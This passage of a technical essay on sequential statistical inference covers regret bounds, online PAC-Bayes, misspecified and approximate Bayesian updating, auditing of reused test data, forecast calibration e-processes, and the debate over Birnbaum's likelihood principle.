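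Orabona shows that absolute loss, the distance between prediction and outcome, is not mixable for any learning rate η. Suppose the outcome is −1 or 1, and two equally weighted forecasters predict −1 and 1. Mixability with η = 1 would require a prediction that loses at most 0.57 for either outcome. But the distances from any prediction to −1 and to 1 add up to at least 2, so the loss is at least 1 for one of the outcomes.

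For losses between 0 and 1 that are not mixable, the learner can follow one forecaster in each round, drawn at random with the current weights. The expected regret is then at most

ln(1/w_j)/η + ηn/8

If the rate is fixed, the second term grows with every round. The next table shows the expected regret, in mistakes, over 10,000 rounds with two forecasters. In the middle column, one forecaster errs in every odd round and the other in every even round. In the last column, one forecaster is always right and the other is always wrong.

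| Learning rate | Regret if the forecasters take turns erring | Regret if one is always right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,155 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 7 |
| 0.0235 | 29 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 693 |

At a rate of 1, a single mistake cuts a forecaster's weight relative to the other's by a factor of 2.7. If the forecasters take turns being wrong, the learner keeps moving weight to the one about to be wrong. A very low rate avoids this, but the learner takes thousands of rounds to abandon a useless forecaster. A rate of 0.0235 minimizes the regret bound for 10,000 rounds and limits the regret to 59 mistakes on any sequence. If the learner doesn't know how many rounds there will be, the rate can start higher and fall roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds so far.

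A rate of 1 also has no fixed meaning for most losses. If a company measures its losses in cents instead of euros, the same rate makes the exponent in the update 100 times as large. Logarithmic loss avoids this problem because its natural unit makes e^(−loss) a probability. But when every model is wrong, a rate of 1 can still mislead an analyst who uses the posterior for more than mixing forecasts, as the next section explains.

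The regret bound also depends on how the learner combines the forecasts. In logistic regression, a standard method for predicting classes, the learner could average the candidate weight vectors and predict with the result. Orabona notes that the safe rate is then on the order of e^(−ZD), where Z limits the size of the inputs and D limits the distance between candidate weight vectors. With ZD = 10, this rate is about 1/22,000, and the regret bound includes a factor of about 22,000. If the learner averages the predicted probabilities instead, a rate of 1 is safe, and the regret bound depends only logarithmically on D. A learner that reports a single weight vector loses this advantage, because the averaged probabilities usually do not correspond to any single logistic regression.

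### What low regret leaves open

A regret bound compares the learner only with the listed competitors. On 15 heads followed by 15 tails, the mixture lost 32.7 bits. A forecaster who always announced 50% would have lost 30 bits, and one who had foreseen the switch could have lost almost nothing. The mixture still met its guarantee, because neither of these forecasters was on the list.

Low regret also doesn't give an interval for a true parameter. The weights move towards the forecasters with the lowest total loss, even if none of them describes how the data arise. The same sequence may have no constant probability of heads to estimate.

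Finally, regret adds up the losses of many forecasts, so the last one hardly affects the total. A learner could predict well for 9,999 rounds and then switch to a terrible rule in the last round, round 10,000. With losses between 0 and 1, the switch would add at most 1 to the regret, but anyone who kept using the new rule would get bad predictions.

### From a sequence of forecasts to one predictor

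*Online-to-batch conversion* turns a regret bound into a bound on the error on new cases. It requires i.i.d. data. Each predictor in the sequence depends only on earlier points, so its loss on the next point is an honest test. One test says little about one predictor, but the errors of many such tests tend to cancel. In Orabona's version, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ

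average expected loss of the n predictors ≤ expected loss of the best competitor + regret bound / n + 2√( 2 ln(2/δ) / n )

With eight forecasters and 10,000 points, exponential weights with the best fixed rate has a regret of at most 102, or 0.010 per point. The last term adds 0.054 at 95% confidence, so the learner's predictors have an average expected loss within 0.065 of the best forecaster's.

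The learner can get a single predictor from this result in three ways:

- If the loss is convex, the learner can average the predictors' parameters, because the loss of the average is at most the average loss.
- For any loss, the learner can draw one of the n predictors at random for each new case.
- The learner can run the algorithm on half of the data, and use the other half to choose the predictor with the lowest loss.

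None of these gives a guarantee for the last predictor as it stands. The i.i.d. assumption is also essential, because it makes a past test informative about future cases. If a shop's customers change in December, a predictor's success in June is little evidence of its error then, even though the regret bound still holds for every month.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for a stream

In *Online PAC-Bayes Learning* (2022), Haddouche and Guedj replace the prior at every step and allow the data to depend on one another in any way. For each point z_i, the learner has a prior P_i, which may depend on all earlier points, and a posterior Q_i. The loss lies between 0 and K. For any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

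Σ_i E_{Q_i}[ E[ℓ(h, z_i) | past] ] ≤ Σ_i ( E_{Q_i}[ℓ(h, z_i)] + KL(Q_i‖P_i)/λ ) + λmK²/2 + ln(1/δ)/λ

where m is the number of points. The inner expectation on the left is the average loss over the values that z_i could have taken, given everything that came before. Under i.i.d. data, it is the ordinary expected loss.

To turn this into an algorithm, the learner uses each posterior as the next prior and chooses the new posterior that minimizes the loss on the latest point plus the KL term. The solution multiplies the old distribution by e^(−λℓ(h, z_i)), which is exponential weights again. As in the Bayesian coin example, after m points the learner has the same distribution as if it had processed them all at once.

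A second version of the bound uses each distribution's loss on the next point, before the update. The prior and posterior are then the same distribution, so the KL terms are zero. With the best λ, the total expected loss exceeds the total observed loss by at most K√(2m ln(1/δ)). For 10,000 points, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, this is 0.024 per point.

Haddouche and Guedj analyze the whole stream together in their proof, so chance errors in different rounds can cancel. They show why it fails to use the simpler approach of applying an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to every point separately and dividing the error probability among the points. In the same example, that approach would add at least 4.9 per point to a loss that cannot exceed 1.

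The bound holds only for one rule for choosing posteriors, fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once. The loss must be bounded, or at least have similarly light tails. Although Haddouche and Guedj speak of an updated definition of regret, their bound does not compare the learner with a competitor, so it can show that low observed losses were not just luck, but not that the learner came close to the best available rule.

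In their experiments, the algorithm's performance depended heavily on the initial prior. They compared the algorithm with online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts one set of parameters after every point. With a normal prior, the algorithm had lower average losses than gradient descent on all three data sets on which they ran it. With a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it did worse every time. The second version of the bound adds the same margin for both priors, so a poor prior affects the bound only through the observed losses.

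### Whether the last posterior gets a guarantee

Wu and colleagues objected that the bound for Haddouche and Guedj's later method covers only an equal mixture of the posteriors. The same objection applies to the 2022 bound. For i.i.d. data, dividing that bound by m gives a bound on the expected loss of a predictor that draws one of the m posteriors at random for each new case. The margin of 0.024 is small because it is averaged over 10,000 posteriors, and the bound could hold even if the last posterior were wrong every time.

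The early, poor posteriors raise the bound. Suppose the observed loss is 0.50 for the first 1,000 points and 0.10 for the other 9,000. The average is 0.14, so the bound for the mixture is 0.164. A learner who decides beforehand to average only the last 5,000 posteriors gets a bound of 0.135, because the lower average loss outweighs the wider margin of 0.035. The learner must still store 5,000 posteriors, which is impractical for large neural networks. Wu and colleagues also list this computational burden as a drawback.

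Some later work does certify the final output of a learning algorithm. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, imagine a game in which an online learner chooses a distribution over rules before each data point. A rule's score is its loss on that point minus its true expected loss, and lower scores are better. Because the learner chooses before seeing the point, its expected total score is zero whatever it does. A competitor that always plays the algorithm's final output has a total score of −n times the gap between that output's expected and empirical loss. The learner's regret is its total score minus the competitor's, which is large when the gap is large, so a low bound on regret implies a small gap. The online learner is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run it.

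The result holds for the outputs of all learning algorithms at once, as long as the data are i.i.d. If the imagined learner uses exponential weights, the result is McAllester's classical PAC-Bayes bound, and the learner's initial distribution is the prior. Lugosi and Neu therefore answer the complaint about aggregates, but the basic version of their bound keeps the original prior and does not carry confidence through a series of new priors.

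For convex losses, Orabona describes a 2019 conversion by Ashok Cutkosky that slightly changes the online algorithm to give a guarantee for the last predictor. The changed algorithm averages the predictors as it learns, so the last one already combines the earlier ones and there is no need to store them. The conversion does not cover losses that are not convex in the weights, such as the error rate of a neural network.

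Recursive PAC-Bayes both replaces the prior and certifies the last posterior, but only for i.i.d. data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) adapted it to robot controllers.

No method can guarantee how well the last posterior will predict future cases if the data are arbitrary. Once the learner has settled on a predictor, an opponent could choose every later outcome to make it fail, without changing the losses already recorded. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that links future cases to past ones. This assumption can be weaker than i.i.d. data, as when Zitouni and colleagues assumed a limit on mixing time in reinforcement learning, but the analyst has to state it and have some reason to believe it.

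## Check that an update has kept its guarantee

Updating formulas still produce a result when their assumptions fail. Bayes' theorem returns a posterior even if the likelihood is wrong, and a PAC-Bayes formula returns a bound even if the prior was chosen using the same data as the bound. Someone auditing a sequence of updates therefore has to look for other signs of failure, such as forecast errors larger than the posterior implies, or a model that has become worse at an old task.

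### A likelihood that fits no truth

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. The prior odds are even, and each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four while each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten in 37% of samples, and the posterior then favours one of the two values by at least a million to one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) use this model in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* to explain how a wrong likelihood can lead to great confidence in an arbitrary answer.

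Their main experiments use linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The true outcome depended on four inputs plus noise, and Bayesian updating averaged over models with 0 to 50 inputs, all of which assumed the same noise variance at every point. When that assumption held, Bayesian updating did very well. In a second experiment, a coin toss made each point either noisy, with twice the variance, or "easy", with all inputs and the outcome exactly zero. The four-input model still contained the right weights and the right average variance. But the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs, and over the first 100 observations its average squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model. It recovered only with much more data, and needed even more when there were 100 inputs to choose from.

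The easy points cause the problem because the model uses a single variance for all points. With 100 observations, about 50 are noisy, and a model with 50 inputs can pass close to nearly all the noisy ones. It can then use a tiny variance, which makes the easy points extremely probable under the model.

The regret bound from the previous section still holds here because it doesn't assume that any of the models is correct. The posterior mixture predicts well under logarithmic loss. It sometimes predicts better than every model in it, because a mixture can have a shape that no single model has. So low logarithmic loss doesn't prove that the posterior has settled on good models. A better check is the ratio of the predictions' actual squared error to the squared error expected under the posterior. A ratio well above 1 means that the posterior is overconfident.

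The best remedy is a likelihood that lets the noise vary. If the analyst doesn't know what is wrong, a *tempered posterior* limits the damage. It raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, which amounts to exponential weights with a learning rate below 1. In the coin example, η = 0.1 turns odds of a million to one into 4 to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η, predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and keeps the η with the lowest total loss. The loss for each prediction is the average loss of single models drawn from the posterior, which removes the advantage of mixing. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and nearly as well when it was right. The usual Bayesian method of choosing η, which maximizes the probability of the data, failed.

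Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model design "evilly chosen" and do not establish how often real data behave this way. SafeBayes has no coverage guarantee. Suppose a model assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for the mean contains the true mean 67% of the time at every sample size. Setting η to 1/4 doubles the interval's width and restores 95% coverage, but an analyst who knew to do this could have corrected the variance instead.

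With tempering, each posterior can still serve as the next prior as long as η stays fixed. If the analyst later changes η, the old batches have the wrong weight and the analyst must process them again.

### Approximate posteriors reused as priors

The posterior of a neural network has no simple formula, so analysts carry an approximation forward to the next update. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested whether a very accurate approximation would stop a network from forgetting old tasks. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method whose draws approach the exact posterior, on a small network with ten hidden units. The network learned five tasks in sequence, each requiring it to separate two classes of points in a plane. After each task, the researchers fitted a flexible density to the draws and used it as the prior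 for the next task.

The network classified every test point correctly when it was trained on all five tasks at once. When it was trained on them in sequence, it forgot the earlier tasks and did hardly better than with a much cruder normal approximation. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fitted density, which left out regions of the posterior that were needed for the next task. Draws from this density still predicted the current task as well as the original draws did, so an auditor who tests only the current task would miss the error, which shows up as falling accuracy on *earlier* tasks.

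Small errors can add up over many updates. According to *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026), an update multiplies a small error in a normal prior's mean by the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. With equal batches, this ratio is 1/2 at the second update but 0.99 at the hundredth, so late updates barely shrink existing errors. Suppose the observations have variance 1, each batch has 100 of them, and the approximation at each update shifts the mean upwards by 0.001. After 100 batches the total error is 0.05, five times the posterior's standard deviation of 0.01, and the 95% credible interval almost never contains the true value.

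An update can also get the interval's width wrong. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026) considers estimating what share of observations comes from each of two sources when nobody records the source. The common variational approximation keeps a Beta distribution and splits each observation between its two parameters, so their sum grows by 1 each time, as if the source were known. If each observation points to the right source only 80% of the time and the shares are equal, the correct interval is 1.67 times as wide as the variational one. Even when centred on the best possible estimate, the variational interval covers the true share only about 76% of the time.

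Later work has found conditions under which the errors stay harmless:

- Lee, Choi and Chae (2025), in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, replace the posterior by a normal distribution after each batch. They prove that the final result becomes indistinguishable from the full posterior if the model is correct and the batches are large enough. When the number of parameters p grows with the data, batches much larger than p³ suffice, which is out of reach for most neural networks. In their simulations, updating after every single observation gave clearly less accurate estimates.
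- Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, considers forecasts made at every step, so the approximation has to be good throughout and not only at the end. The extra loss per step depends on the approximation's distance from the exact posterior, multiplied by the exact posterior's distance from the truth, plus the square of the first distance. If both distances shrink like 1/√t, the total extra loss grows only logarithmically. If the approximation never improves, the bound on the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. Ohn also reports a 2026 method that starts from a good initial estimate and can then use small batches.
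- *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) warns that the approximation with the smallest error now is not always the best choice, because it may make later approximations worse.

The safest remedy is to keep some old data, so that an analyst can occasionally recompute the posterior and compare it with the inherited one. Kessler and colleagues stored 200 examples per task and applied exact Bayesian updates only to a small model of what each class looks like. On handwritten digits that arrived two classes at a time, their method reached 94% accuracy, compared with 33% for the cruder approximation without stored data.

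### Data that drift or depend on one another

Exact updating also fails if the truth changes and the model doesn't allow for it. Kessler and colleagues gave a model with a single constant mean 110 observations centred on −1, then 110 centred on 1. The posterior mean ended near 0, which was never the true mean. With 20 observations from the first group and 200 from the second, it would end near 0.82. In both cases the posterior narrows as if all the observations shared one mean.

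A *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1 lets old evidence fade. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives the update as

new posterior ∝ likelihood of the new data × (old posterior)^λ

This discounts old data as a power prior does, but repeats the discount at every step. With λ = 0.95, the posterior mean in the first example would end at about 0.99, but the posterior would never rest on more than the equivalent of 20 observations. Forgetting also helps only if the current task is the only one that matters. A learner that must still handle the first task needs a model with a separate mean for each task.

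Dependence between observations can make intervals too narrow even without drift. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the average of many observations has three times the variance it would have under independence. A 95% interval calculated assuming independence then covers the true mean only about 74% of the time. The analyst can detect dependence by checking whether successive forecast errors are correlated, and can then model it, treat a whole series as one data point, or use a bound that allows for it.

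In continual learning, where one model learns a series of different tasks, a bound for the newest task does not cover the older ones. *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) gives PAC-Bayes bounds on forgetting, meaning the loss on old tasks after the model has trained on later ones. These bounds account for how much the tasks differ.

A theorem in *Dynamic Feedback Engines* (2025) requires the learner to choose the prior for each task before seeing that task's data, and an auditor can check whether the learner did so. But the theorem's bound contains the true average of a penalty term instead of its measured value, so computing the bound from the data requires a further step.

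*MasFACT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores priors from earlier tasks and picks the most suitable one for each new task. The priors describe how a team of AI agents should pass messages. The paper's bound correctly adds the logarithm of the number of stored priors to account for this choice. It also assumes that small mismatches between the old and new tasks change the loss only slightly, by amounts that depend on unknown constants. Each new task in the experiments had only ten examples, so the bound exceeds the empirical loss by at least 0.49 at 95% confidence, even with a single stored prior and a posterior equal to it. The paper reports 69% less forgetting on average, which is good evidence for the method, but the theorem mainly motivates the training objective and guarantees very little about the result.

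### Test data reused through tuning

Analysts more often misuse test data by trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest test error than by deliberately training on it. Suppose 100 settings all have a true error rate of 10%, and the analyst tests each on 500 points. For a single setting, 38 or fewer errors would support the claim, at the 5% level, that its error rate is below 10%. If the settings err independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 100 passes this test.

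The typical sign is that the selected setting does worse on fresh data than on the data used to select it. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) recommends learn-then-test. The analyst lists the candidate settings and sets a tolerable error rate in advance, tests whether each setting's true error exceeds that rate, and corrects for the number of tests. The analyst can then safely choose any setting that passes, for any reason. In the example, dividing the 5% among 100 settings lowers the limit from 38 errors to 28.

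When tuning runs for many rounds, even the list of candidates depends on earlier results. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), on AI agents whose surrounding software is repeatedly revised, therefore requires a new validation set in each round, drawn after the candidates are fixed. It divides the error allowance among all comparisons in all rounds and accepts a change only if the upper bound on the difference in loss is below zero. With 1,000 tasks per round and a loss between 0 and 1, a single comparison at 95% confidence needs a measured improvement of 0.077. With ten candidates in each of 20 rounds, each comparison needs 0.129. That increase is moderate, but the procedure also uses up 20,000 tasks. Running the same task several times reduces noise without increasing the number of tasks used.

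### Simulate the whole procedure at fixed truths

An auditor who has the analysts' code can run it on artificial data for which the truth is known. The simulation has to include every choice that the analysts based on the data, such as how to tune the method, whether to replace a prior and when to stop.

1. Choose several fixed truths, including no effect, small effects and values where the prior has little mass. Add some that break the model, as Grünwald and van Ommen did with their easy points.
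2. For each truth, generate data and run the complete procedure many times.
3. Count how often the final interval or bound fails, separately for each truth.
4. Compare the worst failure rate with the promised one, allowing for simulation error. With 10,000 runs and 95% coverage, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

The separate counts matter because an average over the truths can hide a failure, as de Heide and Grünwald's simulations of optional stopping showed.

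An easy test for learned predictors is to replace all the labels in a yes-or-no task with fair coin tosses. Every rule then has an expected loss of 0.5. If the procedure reports upper bounds below 0.5 more often than its allowed error rate, some of the data have probably leaked into a prior or a choice of settings. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the guarantee holds, because a very loose bound may stay above 0.5 despite a leak. Simulations can reveal a broken guarantee, but they cannot prove that a guarantee holds in cases they did not include.

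### Monitor the calibration of forecasts

Real outcomes can expose errors that no simulation included. Suppose a model forecasts the next month's inflation each month as a probability distribution. Once the actual figure is known, the analyst records the probability that the forecast gave to lower values. If the forecasts are *calibrated*, these recorded probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 and 1 mean that the forecasts were too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they were too wide.

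*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) turns this into an e-process, which the analyst can check after every outcome. The gambler bets on a Beta distribution fitted to the earlier numbers, and each new number multiplies the capital by the distribution's density at that number. The gambler has no expected gain if the forecasts are calibrated. If the fitted distribution is Beta(0.5, 0.5), a new number of 0.98 multiplies the capital by 2.27 and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64.

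In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method to monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They compared nine models, refitted every month, at horizons from one to twelve months, and treated an e-value of 100 as clear evidence at the one-month horizon. For comparison, they ran a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of evenness once on the full sample.

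The Bayesian models, which forecast inflation jointly with other economic series, were systematically overconfident. For the United States, their e-values rose above 10^15 at some horizons around the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and for the euro area they rose sharply during the inflation surge of 2021–2022. At the one-month horizon, the full-sample test detected neither failure. Another model, which summarizes many economic series in a few factors, looked calibrated for the euro area until late 2022. Its e-value then rose to about 10^7, while the full-sample test gave a p-value of 0.815.

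An e-value can fall while the forecasts are still miscalibrated. In the United States, the factor model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The e-value rose to about 10^4 in the first period, then fell in the second because the gambler was still betting that the forecasts were too wide. The two errors largely cancelled in the full sample, where the p-value was 0.97. Grob and colleagues therefore also plot the fitted distributions, which show how the forecasts were wrong in each period.

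The method is weaker at long horizons because twelve-month forecasts issued in neighbouring months cover mostly the same period. The analyst has to split them into twelve interleaved series, which leaves about 14 forecasts in each for the euro area. The rule in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) also raises the threshold from 100 to about 675 for forecasts twelve steps ahead. In several cases the full-sample test rejected calibration and the e-values did not, though the full-sample test's p-values are unreliable for overlapping forecasts.

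Grob and colleagues' study covers 108 combinations of model, horizon and region. A 1% error rate for each would produce about one false alarm on average, even if all the forecasts were calibrated. This hardly matters for e-values of 10^7, but an organization that monitors many models should divide its error allowance among them.

### Keep a record that another person can check

An auditor can't tell from the final numbers whether a bound is invalid because its prior was chosen using the test data, so the auditor needs a record that the analysts keep as they work. This invented example is for a spam filter with a total error allowance of 5%. The k-th report may use 5%/(k(k + 1)), the division suggested earlier for an open-ended series of reports.

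| | First report | Second report | Third report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data that shaped the prior | None | January | January and February |
| Data in the bound | January | February | March |
| Settings compared on those data | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Looks at those data | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Error allowance for the report | 2.5% | 0.83% | 0.42% |
| Allowance for each comparison | 2.5% | 0.042% | 0.005% |
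| Assumptions | January messages i.i.d. | February messages i.i.d. | March messages i.i.d. |

The first two rows show whether the data in a prior's bound also shaped that prior. With Recursive PAC-Bayes, later batches can enter several bounds, so the record needs one entry for each distribution in the sequence. "Shaped" includes indirect influence, such as an analyst changing the prior after seeing a chart of the March results. The next two rows must include settings and looks that produced nothing useful, because they also used part of the allowance. The three reports have used 3.75 of the 5 percentage points, which leaves 1.25 for all later reports. An e-process would need only one entry for any number of looks, but the record should then include the betting rule and the date the analysts fixed it.

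The last row shows the limits of what each bound covers. The third report covers messages like those in March, so using it in June assumes that spam has not changed. For Bayesian updates, this row should also list the likelihood, any tempering or forgetting factor, and the approximation used to pass on the posterior.

If the record is missing or shows a leak, recalculating the old bound cannot make it valid. The analysts can instead freeze the current predictor and test it once on new data. This gives a valid bound no matter how they built the predictor, as long as the new data are independent and resemble the cases it will be used on.

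## Judge the philosophical objections

An audit can show whether a procedure stayed within its stated error rate, but not whether that rate matters. Some Bayesians argue that the error rate is irrelevant to what we should conclude from the data we have. Some frequentists reply that nobody should trust a conclusion from a method that is often wrong.

### The likelihood principle

Suppose an experimenter reports 3 heads in 12 tosses, and we test whether the coin is fair or favours tails. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives 3 heads or fewer, which is 7.3%. If the plan was to toss until the third head, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin takes 12 tosses or more, which is 3.3%. The same tosses are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

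The likelihood is 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ if the experimenter planned 12 tosses and 55 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ if the plan was to stop at the third head. Constant factors cancel in Bayes' theorem, so a flat prior becomes Beta(4, 10) either way. Under the *likelihood principle*, two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about θ, so the stopping rule is irrelevant once the data are in. The statistician Leonard Savage held this view and called the likelihood "the entire evidence of the experiment" in a 1962 passage that Mayo (2014) quotes in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*.

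A story by John Pratt, which Chugg and colleagues retell, makes the principle attractive. An engineer measures some voltages, all below 10. A statistician notices that the voltmeter cannot read above 10 and wants to recalculate the p-value. The engineer answers that another meter was available for higher readings, so the original p-value stands. The next day the engineer discovers that the other meter was broken, and the statistician wants to recalculate after all. Yet the measurements have not changed, and none was high enough to need the other meter.

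### Birnbaum's derivation

In 1962, Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that many frequentists accept:

- *Sufficiency.* A summary of the data is sufficient if, given the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities whatever θ is. The number of heads in 12 planned tosses is sufficient, because all orders with that number of heads are equally probable. The premise is that two results of one experiment with the same sufficient summary carry the same evidence.
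- *Conditionality.* If a coin flip unrelated to θ decides which of two experiments to run, the result carries the same evidence as if the experimenter had simply run that experiment.

For the coin example, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Imagine that a flip of another, fair coin decides between planning 12 tosses and tossing until the third head.
2. Consider two results of this combined experiment, 3 heads in 12 planned tosses and a third head on toss 12. Given that one of them occurred, it was the planned version with probability 220/(220 + 55), or 80%, whatever θ is. A summary that does not distinguish between the two is therefore sufficient.
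3. By sufficiency, the two results carry the same evidence within the combined experiment.
4. By conditionality, each result carries the same evidence as it would if the experimenter had chosen that plan without a flip.
5. The two results therefore carry the same evidence, even if nobody ever flipped the other coin.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. The table shows three possible reports on the 12 tosses after such a flip. The Bayes factor measures the evidence against a fair coin, using a flat prior on θ for the alternative.

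| Report | If the flip chose 12 tosses | If the flip chose the third head | Premise violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p-value for the experiment that took place | 7.3% | 3.3% | Sufficiency |
| p-value averaged over both experiments | 5.3% | 5.3% | Conditionality |
| Bayes factor | 1.43 | 1.43 | Neither |

### The dispute over the proof

Mayo objects that a frequentist cannot follow steps 3 and 4 together. Step 3 gives both results the same p-value only if the frequentist averages over the two experiments. Conditionality rules out this averaging when we know which experiment took place. The frequentist then reports 7.3% or 3.3%, so the equality in step 5 does not follow. Mayo concludes that a frequentist can accept both premises and still reject the likelihood principle.

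Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that Mayo applies sufficiency to the output of a statistical method but conditionality to the analyst's final conclusion, whereas Birnbaum applied both to the final conclusion. An analyst who concludes 7.3% from one result and 3.3% from another with the same sufficient summary violates sufficiency. Philip Dawid's *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) also defends the theorem as logically sound and argues that Mayo confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a different one by David Cox. Another *Discussion* of Mayo's article (2014) adds that the proof never makes the evidence depend on the result of an experiment that nobody performed.

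The premises as Birnbaum stated them do imply the likelihood principle, so a frequentist has to reject or weaken one of them. In 1970, James Durbin proposed conditioning only on quantities that are part of the shortest sufficient summary. As a third *Discussion* (2014) points out, Birnbaum's proof then fails. In the coin example, the shortest summary leaves out which experiment took place.

Evans (2013) argues in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* that the theorem needs an extra hypothesis, and that once it is added, sufficiency plays no role and the result depends on a known flaw in conditionality. The flaw is that an analyst can often condition on more than one thing. In an example by Evans that Peña and Berger discuss, each outcome consists of two numbers, and neither number alone carries any information about θ, which is 1 or 2. For one outcome, if θ is 1, the best-fitting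 estimate has probability 1/2 of being right when the analyst conditions on the first number and 1/3 when the analyst conditions on the second. The likelihood ratio is 2 either way. Peña and Berger know of no general rule a frequentist can use to choose between the two.

In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) settled the formal part for models with finitely many outcomes and parameter values, and checked their proofs with the software Lean. Four applications of conditionality are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods, so conditionality alone implies the likelihood principle. Their strong form of conditionality covers any part of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ. Peña and Berger note that the proof still needs sufficiency if conditionality covers only a coin flip between two experiments.

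The remaining dispute is whether "carries the same evidence" should work in both directions. Some frequentists see conditioning as an improvement that replaces a cruder description of the experiment with a more relevant one. On that view, the chain of equalities fails because it also has to go from the better description back to the cruder one. Birnbaum came to a similar view, and in 1975 he blamed his "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality" for what he by then called "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

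Birnbaum had already rejected the likelihood principle because likelihoods do not generally let a researcher limit the probability of a misleading conclusion. According to Mayo, he eventually kept it only for comparing two parameter values chosen beforehand. That exception makes sense because, if one of the two values is true, the likelihood ratio favors the other by a factor of 20 or more at most 5% of the time, as in Wald's test.

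### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Peter Armitage, who later worked out with McPherson and Rowe how repeated looks at the data raise the error rate, put the practical objection to Savage. An experimenter who deliberately stops once the data are far enough from a hypothesis will mislead readers who do not know this. Suppose normal data have a true mean of zero and the analyst starts with a flat prior, so that the 95% credible interval is the same as the ordinary confidence interval. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the interval excludes zero is certain to succeed eventually, and the posterior does not reflect this stopping rule.

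Mayo gives a case in which this happens at observation 169. Someone who had planned 169 observations and got the same mean would report p = 5%. If the true mean is zero, the chance of having stopped by then under the stopping rule is about 40%. Cox considered such examples enough to refute the likelihood principle.

The best Bayesian reply is a result that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published in 1996. By the rules of probability, the average of a hypothesis's posterior probability over all possible data equals its prior probability, even with optional stopping. An experiment that was certain to lower the probability would bring this average below the prior, which is impossible, so the experimenter cannot guarantee a particular conclusion.

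For example, suppose the null hypothesis that a mean is exactly zero has prior probability 1/2, and the other half is spread over a standard normal distribution. To lower the null hypothesis's probability to 5%, the experimenter needs a Bayes factor of 19 against it. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 19 is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, by Ville's inequality. Even a reader who is convinced of the null hypothesis can rely on this limit.

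The condition is that the prior is *countably additive*, which means that the probabilities of an endless list of separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole list. A flat prior over all numbers, like the one in Armitage's example, fails this condition. It would give the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on the same probability. The total should be 1, but it would be zero if that probability is zero and infinite if it is positive.

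But a proper prior does not protect every true value. With a standard normal prior and no extra probability at zero, an experimenter can be certain of getting a 95% credible interval that excludes zero when the true mean is zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the prior gives the value zero a probability of zero, so results at zero don't affect the average. An analyst who thinks there may be no effect at all should therefore give that possibility some prior probability. Doing so also supplies the error limit that Armitage's objection requires.

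### Whether long-run error rates matter for the case at hand

An example Cox published in 1958 troubles frequentists for a different reason. In Mayo's version, a coin flip decides which of two instruments measures an unknown quantity θ. One has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of a million. Suppose the imprecise instrument reads 1,700, and we test whether θ is zero. The p-value is 8.9% for that instrument but 4.5% when averaged over both, because the precise one would almost never give such a reading if θ were zero. The averaged test controls the long-run error rate, but the result is significant at the 5% level only because the average includes an instrument that wasn't used.

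The argument against error rates is that we want to know what we can learn about θ from this reading, but an error rate also depends on readings that did not occur. A frequentist can accept both points and answer that the relevant long run consists of measurements with the same instrument. Mayo takes this position and adds that error rates also matter in the single case, because a small p-value is misleading if the procedure easily produces small p-values when there is no effect.

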